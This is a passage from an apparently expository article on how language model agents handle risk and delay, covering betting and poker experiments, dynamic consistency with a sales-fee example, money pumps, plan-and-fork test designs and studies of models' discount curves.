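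They next added the direction to the activations while the model answered, a technique known as steering. Steering towards "settled" and steering towards "open" both slightly raised the average wager, by 7 to 15 francs, and the median change was zero. If the signal controlled the bets, the two should have had opposite effects.

The failed steering attempt is limited evidence that Gemma ignores whether an outcome is open or settled. When the researchers asked the model this directly, the same kind of steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, so it may have been too weak, or applied at the wrong place, to change the wagers. That check also had problems, including duplicated instructions in some prompts. Even without steering, the model answered the direct question correctly only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Gemma may therefore detect a difference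 in wording but be unable to use it as information about money.

Lee and colleagues could also partly predict the bets of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B from the models' activations, but steering the activations along the predictive direction did not change the bets. They then built another direction from the difference between rounds in which the model bet unusually high and unusually low for its balance and the stage of the game. Adding this direction raised the share of the balance that both models bet, and removing it lowered that share by 4 to 5 percentage points. The intervention worked only when they changed six layers together. An earlier attempt on one layer had failed, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from Walsh and Barkett's single-layer result.

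### Models that hardly adjust their bets

In other games, models seem to respond too little to their circumstances. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared five models with 360 people, 120 in each of three tasks. In the betting task, players saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed the colour of the box that hid a coin, and bet 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points. GPT-4o barely changed its bets with the odds.

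People bet about a quarter of their points when six of the ten boxes had the same colour, and much more as the majority grew. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the ratio. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet more than 60%, and GPT-4o generally bet less than 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30%, but noticeably more when the odds were best.

An agent that cares only about expected points should always bet the maximum on the majority colour, so very high, steady bets make sense for it. Steady moderate bets are harder to explain. Under constant relative risk aversion, an agent that bets half its points at odds of 6 to 4 must have a coefficient of relative risk aversion (r) of about 0.37, while one that bets half at 9 to 1 must have r = 2. An agent that bets half at both therefore behaves as if it becomes more risk-averse when its odds improve. It is failing to respond to the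 odds rather than to history, but a researcher who let the odds vary between rounds could easily mistake this for a drifting risk attitude.

The same models did use their history when it contained useful information. In a card game with hidden payoffs, all five learned to avoid the bad decks and scored higher than people. A learning model fitted to the choices showed that every language model except GPT-4o reacted more strongly to penalties than people did. The past results listed in each prompt can therefore strongly affect a model's choices in one game, even if its bets stay almost flat in another.

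A model's beliefs can also be rigid. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played a slot machine with unknown odds while role-playing one of three people with different finances and goals. Its estimates of the machine's risk and fairness settled within a few rounds and barely changed across 50 rounds of results. If an agent like this changes its bets late in a game, a change in its stated beliefs is unlikely to be the reason.

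### Recent models at the poker table

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at six-player Texas Hold'em poker. They recorded how often a model entered a hand, meaning it chose to put chips in the pot before any shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage. Each player normally started with 1,000 chips. When all six players were copies of one model, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered 18% to 23%.

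The researchers then made the game more expensive for everyone by raising the larger of its two compulsory bets from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. The share of hands Claude entered fell by nearly 5 percentage points per step on average. GPT-5.4 cut back more on raising than on entering, and Gemini hardly changed. In another test, one player had only 500 or 100 chips while the others kept 1,000. Most models played more cautiously with fewer chips, and Gemini again stayed almost the same.

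This is the opposite of what a desperate gambler would do, but the study doesn't test loss chasing, because the models saw only the current state of the game. A model with 500 chips could not tell whether it had lost half its money or started with that amount. Playing differently with fewer chips can also be good strategy, because the number of chips limits how much a player can win or lose in a hand. The study measures how models respond to their resources, and an agent with a stable risk attitude could produce the same results.

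The experiments show that a record of wins and losses can change what a model does, but they don't show that it changes the model's risk attitude. In the slot machine task, much of the effect is that models keep making bad bets when they should stop. In Walsh and Barkett's scenarios, wagers vary with earlier losses, but this may be partly because of the sums mentioned. The models that played poker are recent enough to be informative about agents now in use, but they had no record of wins and losses to respond to.

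A small change to the poker game's prompt could provide the missing test. Copies of a model would get the same cards and the same 500 chips, but the prompt would give one of three histories. In the first, the player started the session with 500 chips. In the second, the player started with 1,000 and lost half through bad luck. In the third, the player had the same loss but then paid up and began a new session. The opponents would be new in every version, so the loss would carry no information about how they play. If a model entered or raised more often only after the unpaid loss, it would match the human pattern, and differences in cards, chips or opponents could not explain the result.

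## Testing whether an agent follows its own plan under risk

A customer asks a software firm to quote for a project, but there is a 75% chance that the customer will cancel and the firm will earn nothing. If the project goes ahead, the firm's sales agent can charge either a fixed fee of $3,000 or a performance fee that has an 80% chance of paying $4,000 and otherwise pays nothing. The owner asks the agent to plan which fee it will charge. Before the customer decides, the fixed fee amounts to a 25% chance of $3,000, and the performance fee to a 20% chance of $4,000 (0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20). The agent plans to charge the performance fee. A week later the customer goes ahead, and the agent charges the fixed fee instead.

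Many people prefer the larger prize when both chances of winning are small, but prefer the smaller prize when it is certain. Economists call this the common ratio effect because the ratio between the probabilities is the same in both choices (25% to 20%, and 100% to 80%).

No stable attitude to risk can produce the switch in an agent that maximises expected utility. If the utility of earning nothing is zero, planning for the performance fee requires

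0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), so the agent should also prefer the performance fee once the customer goes ahead.

An agent can switch if it weights outcomes by something other than their probabilities. Suppose it values money in proportion to the amount, but treats a 20% chance as 0.26, a 25% chance as 0.29 and an 80% chance as 0.61, which are roughly the weights that prospect theory uses for people. In advance, it prefers the performance fee, which is worth 0.26 × $4,000 = $1,040 to it, to the fixed fee, which is worth 0.29 × $3,000 = $870. Once the customer goes ahead, the performance fee is worth 0.61 × $4,000 = $2,440, so the agent switches to the certain $3,000. It switches because it treats a 20% chance as only slightly worse than a 25% chance, but an 80% chance as much worse than certainty.

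### Three conditions that cannot all hold

The agent's two preferences conflict with three conditions that each look reasonable. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to do what it planned. Separability, sometimes called consequentialism, requires it to judge a later choice only by what can still happen. Reduction requires it to treat a two-stage lottery like the one-stage lottery with the same final odds.

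Reduction requires the agent to plan to charge the performance fee, because it prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Once the risk of cancellation has passed, separability requires it to charge the fixed fee instead, because it prefers a sure $3,000, and so it breaks its plan. An agent with these preferences has to give up at least one of the three conditions.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues for giving up separability. He holds that a risk the agent has borne can still matter to its next choice, even after the agent has survived it. Such an agent charges the performance fee as planned, although it would have taken the sure $3,000 if the customer had never been likely to cancel. An agent that gives up reduction could instead plan backwards from the last choice. It would intend from the start to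 charge the fixed fee, but would still pick the 20% chance of $4,000 if offered it as a single lottery.

A researcher can identify which condition fails by asking about the fees in five ways, each changing one thing from the previous version.

| Version | What the agent faces | Condition tested against the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Single lottery | A 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000 | |
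| Two-stage lottery | A 25% chance of receiving $3,000, or a 25% chance of receiving a ticket with an 80% chance of $4,000 | Reduction |
| Binding plan | The customer may cancel, and the agent must fix now which fee it will charge otherwise | Describing the options as a decision makes no difference |
| Later choice | The customer has gone ahead, and the agent picks a fee | Following the plan |
| Isolated choice | A sure $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000, with no mention of cancellation | Separability |

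These comparisons correspond to the four principles that Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested on people with real money in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*. They found a violation only of timing independence, the principle that people should make the same choice before a lottery as after it. The table tests this principle by comparing the binding plan with the later choice. So in their experiment, the common ratio effect came from people who would commit to one option before the lottery and choose the other after it.

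Later work on separability is consistent with this result. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, gave three groups the same decision after different histories. The revised version, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), calls this a "clean and harsh test" and reports no evidence of a violation. Reduction may hold less consistently. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested all three conditions on the same participants and found that violations of reduction depended heavily on how large the probabilities were. A tester should therefore repeat the five questions with other odds, such as a 50% chance of cancellation.

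Random variation can also produce a gap between plans and choices. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility with the logit rule's noise, and charges the fixed fee 80% of the time once the customer goes ahead. When the agent plans, there is still a 75% chance that the customer will cancel, which cuts the difference in expected utility between the two fees to a quarter. With the same noise, the agent will plan to charge the fixed fee only 59% of the time. This gap of 21 percentage points involves no change in preference. But the noise can't explain an agent that usually plans one fee and usually charges the other, because it leaves the same fee more common in both plans and choices.

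### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz distinguished three types of people whose preferences will change: those who do not notice the problem, those who bind themselves in advance, and those who plan around it. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) traces this standard classification to him.

A naive agent doesn't foresee the change. It plans to charge the performance fee, then charges the fixed fee. The firm ends up with a 25% chance of $3,000, which the agent had ranked lower when it made the plan.

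A sophisticated agent predicts that it will charge the fixed fee, so it treats the plan to charge the performance fee as unavailable. If bidding for the project cost $900, the naive agent would bid, because it expects to carry out a plan worth $1,040. The sophisticated agent would decline, because it expects an outcome worth only $870. It would bid if the owner could lock in the performance fee, and if bidding were free, it would pay up to $170 to have that fee locked in.

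A resolute agent, a type that the philosopher Edward McClennen described, makes the plan and keeps to it without anything forcing it to. It would take the sure $3,000 if it faced the choice without an earlier plan, but it charges the performance fee because it planned to.

| Agent | Intends to charge | Charges | Pays to lock in the performance fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Performance fee | Fixed fee | No |
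| Sophisticated | Fixed fee, unless it can lock in the other | Fixed fee, unless locked | Yes |
| Resolute | Performance fee | Performance fee | No |

He and Zhou point out that no uniform criterion exists for comparing these types of agent, and that a naive agent sometimes does better in the long run than a sophisticated one.

### A money pump, and how an agent can avoid it

The classic argument against dynamic inconsistency is that a broker can profit from it at no risk. Suppose the customer has offered the fixed fee if the project goes ahead, and a broker can change the terms. Before the customer decides, the broker offers to replace the fixed fee with the performance fee for $100. The agent values the change at $170, so it pays. If the customer then cancels, the firm has lost $100. If the customer goes ahead, the broker offers to change the terms back for $400. The agent now values the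 fixed fee at $560 more than the performance fee, so it pays again.

The firm is then back to its original terms and has paid $500. Whether or not the customer cancels, the firm has less money than if it had refused both offers, and its average loss is 0.75 × $100 + 0.25 × $500 = $200.

A sophisticated agent avoids both payments by looking ahead. It knows that it would pay to reverse the first change, so it refuses that change. This requires knowing what offers are coming, so a broker who keeps the second offer secret could still collect both payments. Refusing also leaves the agent with the fixed fee, which it ranked lower at first.

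A resolute agent pays the first $100 and refuses the second offer, so it keeps what it paid for. Critics ask why it should refuse, since it would now prefer $2,600 for certain ($3,000 less the $400 payment) to the performance fee. McClennen answers that personal rules can give an agent a reason to follow its plan. Machina's agent doesn't face this conflict, because the risk it has already faced makes it still prefer the performance fee. Both responses depend on letting the past affect the choice, so anyone who thinks rationality requires separability will reject them.

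There is a similar argument against incomplete preferences, in which an agent does not rank some pairs of options. Suppose it ranks a $3,100 fee above a $3,000 fee, but cannot rank either against a smaller fee plus an introduction to a new customer. It might trade the $3,100 fee for the smaller fee and the introduction, then trade those for the $3,000 fee, and end up $100 worse off. The agent can prevent this by never accepting an option that it ranks below one it has already given up. This lets it keep its incomplete preferences, but it too makes the agent's choices depend on its earlier ones.

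A practical check that also follows from the two arguments is to charge the agent for each switch. This helps to distinguish an agent that can't rank the fixed fee against the performance fee from one whose ranking changes. The first might switch between them for nothing, but it has no reason to pay $100 to switch one way and $400 to switch back.

### People who plan to stop after losses

In the two-stage example, the agent reaches its choice without having won or lost anything. A plan for repeated gambles has to cover what to do after a win and after a loss. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, found that people tend to start gambling with a plan to stop after losses and continue after gains, then do the reverse. The figures that follow come from the working paper, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023).

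The field data cover 187,521 customers of an online broker who traded between 2013 and 2015, mostly betting on currency prices. The broker required customers to set a loss limit and a gain limit for every position, which closed automatically if it reached either one. Customers could move the limits later or close the position by hand. When they opened positions, 46% of traders most often set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, and 32% most often did the opposite. Across all positions, the loss limit was closer in 39% and the gain limit was closer in 34%.

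The most common response to a loss was to move the loss limit further away, while the most common response to a gain was to close the position before it reached the gain limit. Including the effect of borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points wider than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points wider than its gain limit.

A trader who widens a loss limit may have become more optimistic about the price, and the broker's records do not include traders' beliefs. The researchers dealt with this problem in the laboratory by having participants bet on a fair coin. In each of up to 26 rounds, participants could bet 50 cents or stop for good. The researchers randomly assigned them either to decide round by round or to set binding limits before the first bet. Another group could bet only once.

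Of the planners who chose to bet, 84% set a smaller limit for losses than for gains. On average, they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or gaining $7.99. Participants who decided round by round were 19 to 27 percentage points more likely to continue past each of rounds 2 to 6 if they had lost the first bet than if they had won it. The planners' limits implied that they would be 3 to 12 points more likely to continue after winning the first bet. Because the first result was a matter of luck, differences between cautious and bold people cannot explain the pattern. In later rounds, the effect of the first result was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

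Prospect theory can explain both the plans and the departures from them. Suppose someone can make two even bets of $100 and plans to make the second only if she wins the first. She then has a 25% chance of winning $200, a 25% chance of breaking even and a 50% chance of losing $100. If she overweights the 25% chance of $200, the plan looks better to her than a single bet. Once she has won the first bet, the chance of reaching $200 is 50%, which she overweights much less if at all, so she prefers to keep her $100. After a loss, she is tempted to bet again for the chance to get back to zero. In the fee example, too, the agent compares the options differently when small chances become large ones, because it weights them differently.

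Some people seem to foresee that they won't follow their plans. About 95% of participants placed the first bet when their limits were binding, compared with 82% when they decided round by round. Co-author Alex Imas estimates that 20% of people are wary of gambling because they expect to depart from their plans, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where he works. But people also trust commitments that do not bind them. In a further experiment with 149 participants, those who could override their limits were about as willing to start as those who could not. Of the participants who reached a limit they could override, 81% kept betting.

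The wording of the later question made a large difference. In another experiment, 160 people played the first round and then stated limits for their total loss and total gain, including what they had already won or lost. Whether they had won or lost, they set the gain limit at more than twice the loss limit, much as people do when planning in advance. Asking about final totals seems to have brought back the attitude behind the plan. A test of a language model should therefore use more than one wording for the later question, because an inconsistency may appear under only one of them.

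In the main experiment, one group of people wrote the plans and another made the round-by-round choices, because writing a plan can change what a person does later. With a language model, researchers can collect both from copies of the same agent.

### A plan-and-fork test for a language model agent

The first step is to get a complete plan from the agent, with a decision for every situation it might reach. The fee example needs only one decision, but repeated bets need many. A plan for five bets needs 31 decisions if the order of wins and losses matters, or 15 if only the agent's balance matters.

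A pair of fixed limits is easier to write but leaves out some plans. In *Eliciting Stopping Times*, Ebert and Voigt (2023) had people write complete plans for taking a risk up to five times, and let some of them make their plans depend on the order of results or a random device. Most plans were to continue when winning and stop when losing, with a stopping point that rose as profits grew. A single loss limit can't express such a plan. If the sales agent had a plan like this and the researcher recorded only its starting limit, the agent would seem to break its plan when it stopped early after a run of wins.

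Next, the researcher runs the agent with scripted results, so that at least one run reaches each point the plan covers. She forks the context at each point and asks the copies to choose. She can skip points that the agent can't reach if it follows its plan. For example, a plan to stop after one loss includes no instruction for a bet after that loss.

Some mismatches will occur by chance. For example, an agent might prefer the performance fee in 70% of calls when planning, and in 70% when choosing, regardless of which plan it wrote. Its plan and choice would then differ in 42% of runs, with equal numbers of switches to and from the fixed fee. A systematic change in preference would make one kind of switch more common, so the researcher should report the two separately.

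The researcher then has to compare copies of the model that can see the plan with copies that can't. A person may remember a written plan after losing the paper, but if the researcher deletes both the plan and the request for it from a language model's context, the model is in exactly the same state as if nobody had asked for a plan. To hide only the plan's contents, she can leave the request in place and replace the plan with a note that the agent wrote one and filed it. If the provider keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, she must remove that too, since it may contain the plan.

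Copies that were never asked for a plan show what the agent does by default. Comparing them with the hidden-plan copies shows whether knowing that it made a plan changes the agent's choice, perhaps because it tries to work out what it must have decided. Comparing the hidden-plan and visible-plan copies shows what further effect seeing the text of the plan has.

An agent that follows a visible plan might be resolute or just repeating an answer it can see. To separate these explanations, the researcher can show some copies the same plan but attribute it to an unrelated agent working for another firm. The table gives idealised results for four agents that all prefer the performance fee when planning and the fixed fee in isolation. Each figure is the share of copies that charge the performance fee.

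| What the copies see | Breaks its plan | Counts past risk | Keeps its own plan | Copies any plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two fees, with no earlier risk | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The customer might have cancelled but went ahead; nobody asked for a plan | 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, with the agent's own plan to charge the performance fee | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The same plan, attributed to an unrelated agent | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

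The agent that takes past risk into account is the kind Machina had in mind, and it makes the same choice whether or not it sees a plan. The last two agents can be told apart only by giving them someone else's plan. Even then, an agent might follow another firm's plan because it takes the plan as advice. To help rule this out, the plan can include an obvious mistake, such as an instruction to accept $2,900 from a customer who is offering $3,000 for the same work. An agent that carries out this instruction is following the text regardless of its own preferences.

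Copying the plan may be good enough for the firm, which mainly wants the agent to do what it agreed with the owner. But the plan may drop out of the context, for example when the agent summarises a long conversation. The hidden and never-asked conditions show how the agent would behave in that case.

### Offering a commitment at a price

Before the customer decides, the researcher offers some copies of the agent a binding commitment to the performance fee, at prices from nothing to a few hundred dollars. The researcher should explain in the prompt that, without the commitment, the agent can choose again later. A naive or resolute agent should refuse to pay, since it expects to carry out its plan anyway. A sophisticated agent with the weights used above should pay up to $170. The researcher can also measure foresight by asking other copies which fee they expect to charge, since a sophisticated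 agent should predict the fixed fee.

A model may also buy the commitment because the word "commitment" sounds prudent. The researcher can check this by making the same offer where the agent has no reason to change its mind, such as a choice between a certain $3,000 and a certain $2,500. If the agent still pays, it buys commitments even when it has no use for them. She should also compare a commitment enforced by the program running the agent with a note in the agent's memory file, which the agent can ignore. If the agent pays as much for the note and then ignores it, it has wrongly relied on the note to bind it, like the people whose limits did not bind them.

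### Checking that beliefs have not shifted

A change in beliefs could also explain a broken plan. If the agent now thinks the performance fee has only a 65% chance of paying, the fee's expected value is $2,600, and charging the fixed fee is reasonable. To check for this, the researcher can ask some copies of the agent for this probability when they plan and other copies when they choose.

Inconsistency is harder to prove when people receive new information between choices. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* analyses studies that ask people for a preference, give them information and then ask again. For a common class of preferences, in which a person has one best option and likes others less the further they are from it, such a study can reject consistency only if the later ranking of some pair is always the reverse of the earlier one. A consistent person would also show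 occasional reversals as different news arrives. The fee example avoids most of this difficulty if the plan applies only when the customer goes ahead, and if going ahead reveals nothing else. The prompt should state that the decision to proceed does not affect the 80% chance.

In practical work the odds are rarely stated, so the test depends on whether a model's reported probabilities match the ones it acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using simplified medical cases from four settings. In one context, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate context it chose an action for the same case.

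The researchers mainly checked whether the model's action helps to predict the patient's true condition once the model's reported probability is known. If a model reports 30% for a hundred patients but treats only half of them, and the treated patients are ill more often than the rest, it must have used information in choosing that its reported probability left out. A model that gave random probabilities and took random actions would pass this check, so the researchers also tested whether actions shifted in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. This second test does not require them to assume how much the model values each outcome.

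The models' reports omitted some of the information that their actions revealed, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. This gives some support for asking a forked copy of a strong model for its beliefs, although a small change in its answer could be misleading. Each case called for a single medical decision, so the result may not apply to an agent that has been winning and losing money for a week.

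Yamin and colleagues did not ask models for plans, so their results do not show whether a model would follow one. The slot-machine experiments are closer to such a test, since some models raised their own targets after reaching them. But a target is only part of a plan, and the instruction to set one was still in the prompt. A more direct test would run the same games with a complete written plan and remove the instruction after the first round.

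## Testing choices between sooner and later rewards

A customer who disputes a bill offers the software firm $100 now or $150 in ten days, and the sales agent takes the $100. For a second bill, the customer offers $100 in thirty days or $150 in forty, and the agent picks the $150. Both offers add $50 for waiting ten more days. If the agent still favours immediate money when the thirty days are up, it will want to switch to the $100. It would then be breaking its plan because a distant payment has become a near one, whereas in the fee example it did so because a small chance had become a large one.

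### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Under hyperbolic discounting, an amount A that arrives in D days is worth

A / (1 + kD)

today, where k measures how steeply the agent discounts. An agent with k = 0.1 would make both of the sales agent's choices.

| Offer | Value of the $100 | Value of the $150 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
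| $100 now or $150 in 10 days | 100 | 150/2 = 75 | $100 |
| $100 in 30 days or $150 in 40 days | 100/4 = 25 | 150/5 = 30 | $150 |

When the $100 is ten days away, each payment is worth $50 to the agent, so it is indifferent between them. Until then it plans to wait for the $150, but afterwards it prefers the $100. *Theoretical frameworks for neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice* (2011) explains that a hyperbolic discounter's rate is k/(1 + kD), which falls as the delay D grows. With k = 0.1, the rate is 10% a day for a payment due now but 2.5% a day for one due in thirty days, so ten extra days matter less when they are far off.

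An exponential discounter takes off the same fraction for every day of waiting, so its formula is A × δ^D, with δ a little below 1. In the first offer, the $150 is worth 1.5 × δ^10 times as much as the $100. In the second, the ratio is

(150 × δ^40) / (100 × δ^30) = 1.5 × δ^10,

which is the same number. At δ = 0.95 the ratio is 0.90, and the agent takes the $100 both times. At δ = 0.97 it is 1.11, and the agent waits both times. An exponential discounter can be extremely impatient, but moving both dates back never reverses its choice.

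A third formula, which *Temptation* (2024) traces to Laibson's work in 1997, multiplies the value of every future reward by an extra factor, β. If β is below 1, the agent has present bias. It gives extra weight to an immediate reward, and this extra weight disappears when both rewards lie in the future. With β = 0.6 and almost no other discounting, the agent values $150 in ten days at about $90, so it prefers $100 now. Once neither payment is immediate, it values the $100 at about $60 and the $150 still at about $90, so it prefers the $150.

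To distinguish this from hyperbolic discounting, the researcher can delay both payments by one day. The agent with β = 0.6 then switches to the $150, but the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 still takes the $100, which it values at about $91, compared with $71 for the $150. Repeating the question with delays of 5, 15 and 30 days shows when an agent switches. The researcher should also state in the prompt whether the firm can borrow. A firm that can borrow $100 for ten days at an ordinary interest rate should wait for the $150 in both offers, however much its owner prefers immediate money.

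### Separating three kinds of consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that a test can easily confuse. Three questions are enough to separate them.

| Question | When the agent answers | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate choice | Today | $100 today or $150 in 10 days |
| Advance choice | Today | $100 in 30 days or $150 in 40 days |
| Later choice | 30 days from now | $100 that day or $150 in 10 days |

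Stationarity requires the immediate and advance choices to match, so delaying both payments equally doesn't change the choice. Time invariance requires the immediate and later choices to match, so the agent answers the same question the same way a month later. Time consistency requires the advance and later choices to match. Those two choices are between the same payments on the same dates, so an agent that chooses differently the second time abandons its earlier choice.

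Because there are only two possible answers, the agent either gives the same answer all three times or gives one that differs from the other two, so no property can fail alone.

| Answer that differs | Property that still holds | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Advance choice | Time invariance | The agent always favours immediate money |
| Immediate choice | Time consistency | The firm has rent to pay this week, but no bill next month |
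| Later choice | Stationarity | The agent becomes more or less patient during the month |

The firm with rent to pay is behaving sensibly, because it needs the $100 today, knows that it won't be short next month, and sticks to its advance choice when the month is over. *Time consistency and stationarity* gives a similar example about having wine on a particular day, and argues that time consistency has some appeal as a requirement but stationarity has none.

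Halevy ran experiments with people in which the sooner reward could be immediate. At least half of the participants were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those were also stationary. About half of the inconsistent participants had stationary preferences, so present bias could not explain inconsistency in that group. If exactly half of all participants were time consistent, using stationarity to judge time consistency would misclassify three in eight participants.

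### What "later" means for a language model

A one-shot questionnaire collects only the immediate and advance choices, so it tests only stationarity. To test time consistency, the researcher also needs to know the later choice. With a bare language model, she can largely infer it from the immediate choice, because in a fresh call that mentions no date, the later question is worded exactly like the immediate one. Unless the provider has changed something, the model should pick the $100 as often a month later as it does now. Time invariance then holds automatically, so a failure of stationarity implies time inconsistency.

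The sales agent is different because it keeps records. By day thirty its context contains a month of customers, payments and earlier decisions, any of which could change its answer. A researcher has to decide what counts as the passing of time for such an agent.

The easiest method is to send the model the same prompt in two separate calls and change only the stated date. Today is 1 March in one call and 31 March in the other, and both offer $100 on 31 March or $150 on 10 April. This shows how the model uses a date, but not how it responds to a month of experience. Since a particular date can matter for other reasons, such as a tax deadline, the researcher should repeat the test with several starting dates.

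The researcher can also have the agent handle thirty turns of ordinary work, each described as one day, then fork the context and ask for the later choice. The turns add text as well as time, so a control version should contain the same thirty turns but describe them all as happening on one day.

Running the agent for thirty real days with a memory file comes closest to actual use, but it is slow. The agent also needs a clock in its context to show that a month has passed. Repeating the immediate choice in fresh calls at the start and end of the month would reveal a change in the underlying model.

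Every version of the prompt should state that both payments are certain. Otherwise, a model may take the $100 because it doubts that the customer will pay later, and its choice would reflect a belief about risk rather than a preference about time.

### Where the discounting results conflict

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a direct test of stationarity. The test offers a model a smaller immediate reward or a larger later one, then moves both dates far into the future, and counts a switch to the larger reward as hyperbolic discounting. *CogBench* (2024) also asks about payments that both lie in the future, such as $500 in 12 months or $600 in 24. But it combines the answers to several kinds of question into one score from 0 to 19, and a model that always takes the sooner payment scores 19. Such a model's choices are stationary, so the score measures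 impatience better than present bias.

Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that one utility function can represent a model's preferences. They also measured how models discount future money by having them choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the future sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, a dollar at that delay is worth 50 cents today. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's discounting closely, while an exponential curve fitted it poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models.

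The sooner payment in this experiment was always immediate, so the researchers never saw GPT-4o reverse a choice. The curve predicts that it would, but only if its direct choice between two future payments matches the values it gives them separately. The researchers also excluded models without consistent curves from the main analysis, so the result describes only models that had them.

Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone doesn't establish this. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month values $1,000 in five years at about $16, while an exponential discounter that takes off 1% a month values it at about $547.

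In January 2026, Tak and colleagues found that many models had no regular discount curve at all. They tested open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on choices between a smaller sooner sum and a larger later one. They then fitted

P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r))),

where d is the extra wait and r is how much larger the later sum is, as a proportion of the sooner one. A longer wait should make a model less willing to wait, and a larger premium should make it more willing. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, the fitted curve implied that longer waits required smaller premiums. Most of the other models also lacked the expected pattern. The larger Qwen3-8B had it most clearly, with reasoning on or off, although reasoning changed the premium it required.

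This formula includes the length of the wait but not its starting date, so it can't detect a failure of stationarity. The questions include choices between $20 today and $25 in two weeks, $20 in two weeks and $25 in four, and $20 in four weeks and $25 in six, with the same series repeated for six other pairs of amounts. Comparing the answers within each series would test stationarity without any new model calls.

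Findings also conflict on how patient models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted a hyperbola to choices over sums up to $1,000 and delays from a month to 50 years, and found that every model discounted more steeply than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later, and reported the opposite.

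They then measured patience a second way. For each of the 27 questions, they raised or lowered the later sum, halving the search range each time, until they found the amount at which the model's answer changed. The table shows what the estimates of k imply for $100 due in thirty days.

| Measurement | k per day | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $95 |
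| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $93 |
| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | $72 |
| Qwen3-4B, flip points, median | 0.018 | $65 |
| Qwen3-4B, flip points, mean | 0.076 | $30 |

Qwen3-4B looks about five times as patient as people on the questionnaire, but less patient than people when judged by the flip points. Since changing the method can reverse the conclusion for the same model, the difference between the two studies may be due more to their methods than to two years of progress in the models.

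The search for flip points assumes that the model takes the money now when the amount offered for waiting is below some threshold, and waits when it is above. One stray answer early on sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and it can't return to the right half. Repeating each question near the apparent flip point many times would show whether a real threshold exists.

No method would work on some of Qwen3-4B's answers. When it reasoned before answering, the researchers found a flip point for only 10 of the 27 questions, compared with 26 when it answered directly. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, on the grounds that the money would be available immediately. In another case, it role-played a heroin user choosing between $47 now and a later sum of either $924 or $925. It gave almost the same argument for taking the $47 both times, but answered "now" when the later sum was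 $924 and "later" when it was $925.

Both 2026 studies, using different methods, suggest that Qwen3-4B has no well-behaved discount function. Their results differ for Qwen3-8B. The January study found a regular curve, but the June study found flip points for only 8 of 27 questions. Both results could be correct, because a curve fitted to hundreds of answers can slope the right way on average even when individual answers are erratic. Running both methods on the same version of the model, with repeated calls, would resolve the discrepancy.

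The wording of the prompt can also affect the choice. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

A separate experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues is more informative about current models. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline by which the money had to have its effect. When the deadline was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose the $20,000 in these cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model, chose it half the time because it mostly picked whichever option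 was listed first.

Without a deadline, even some strong models' choices depended on the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first. GPT-5.4 chose it 92% and 83% of the time, respectively, which looks much more like a preference.

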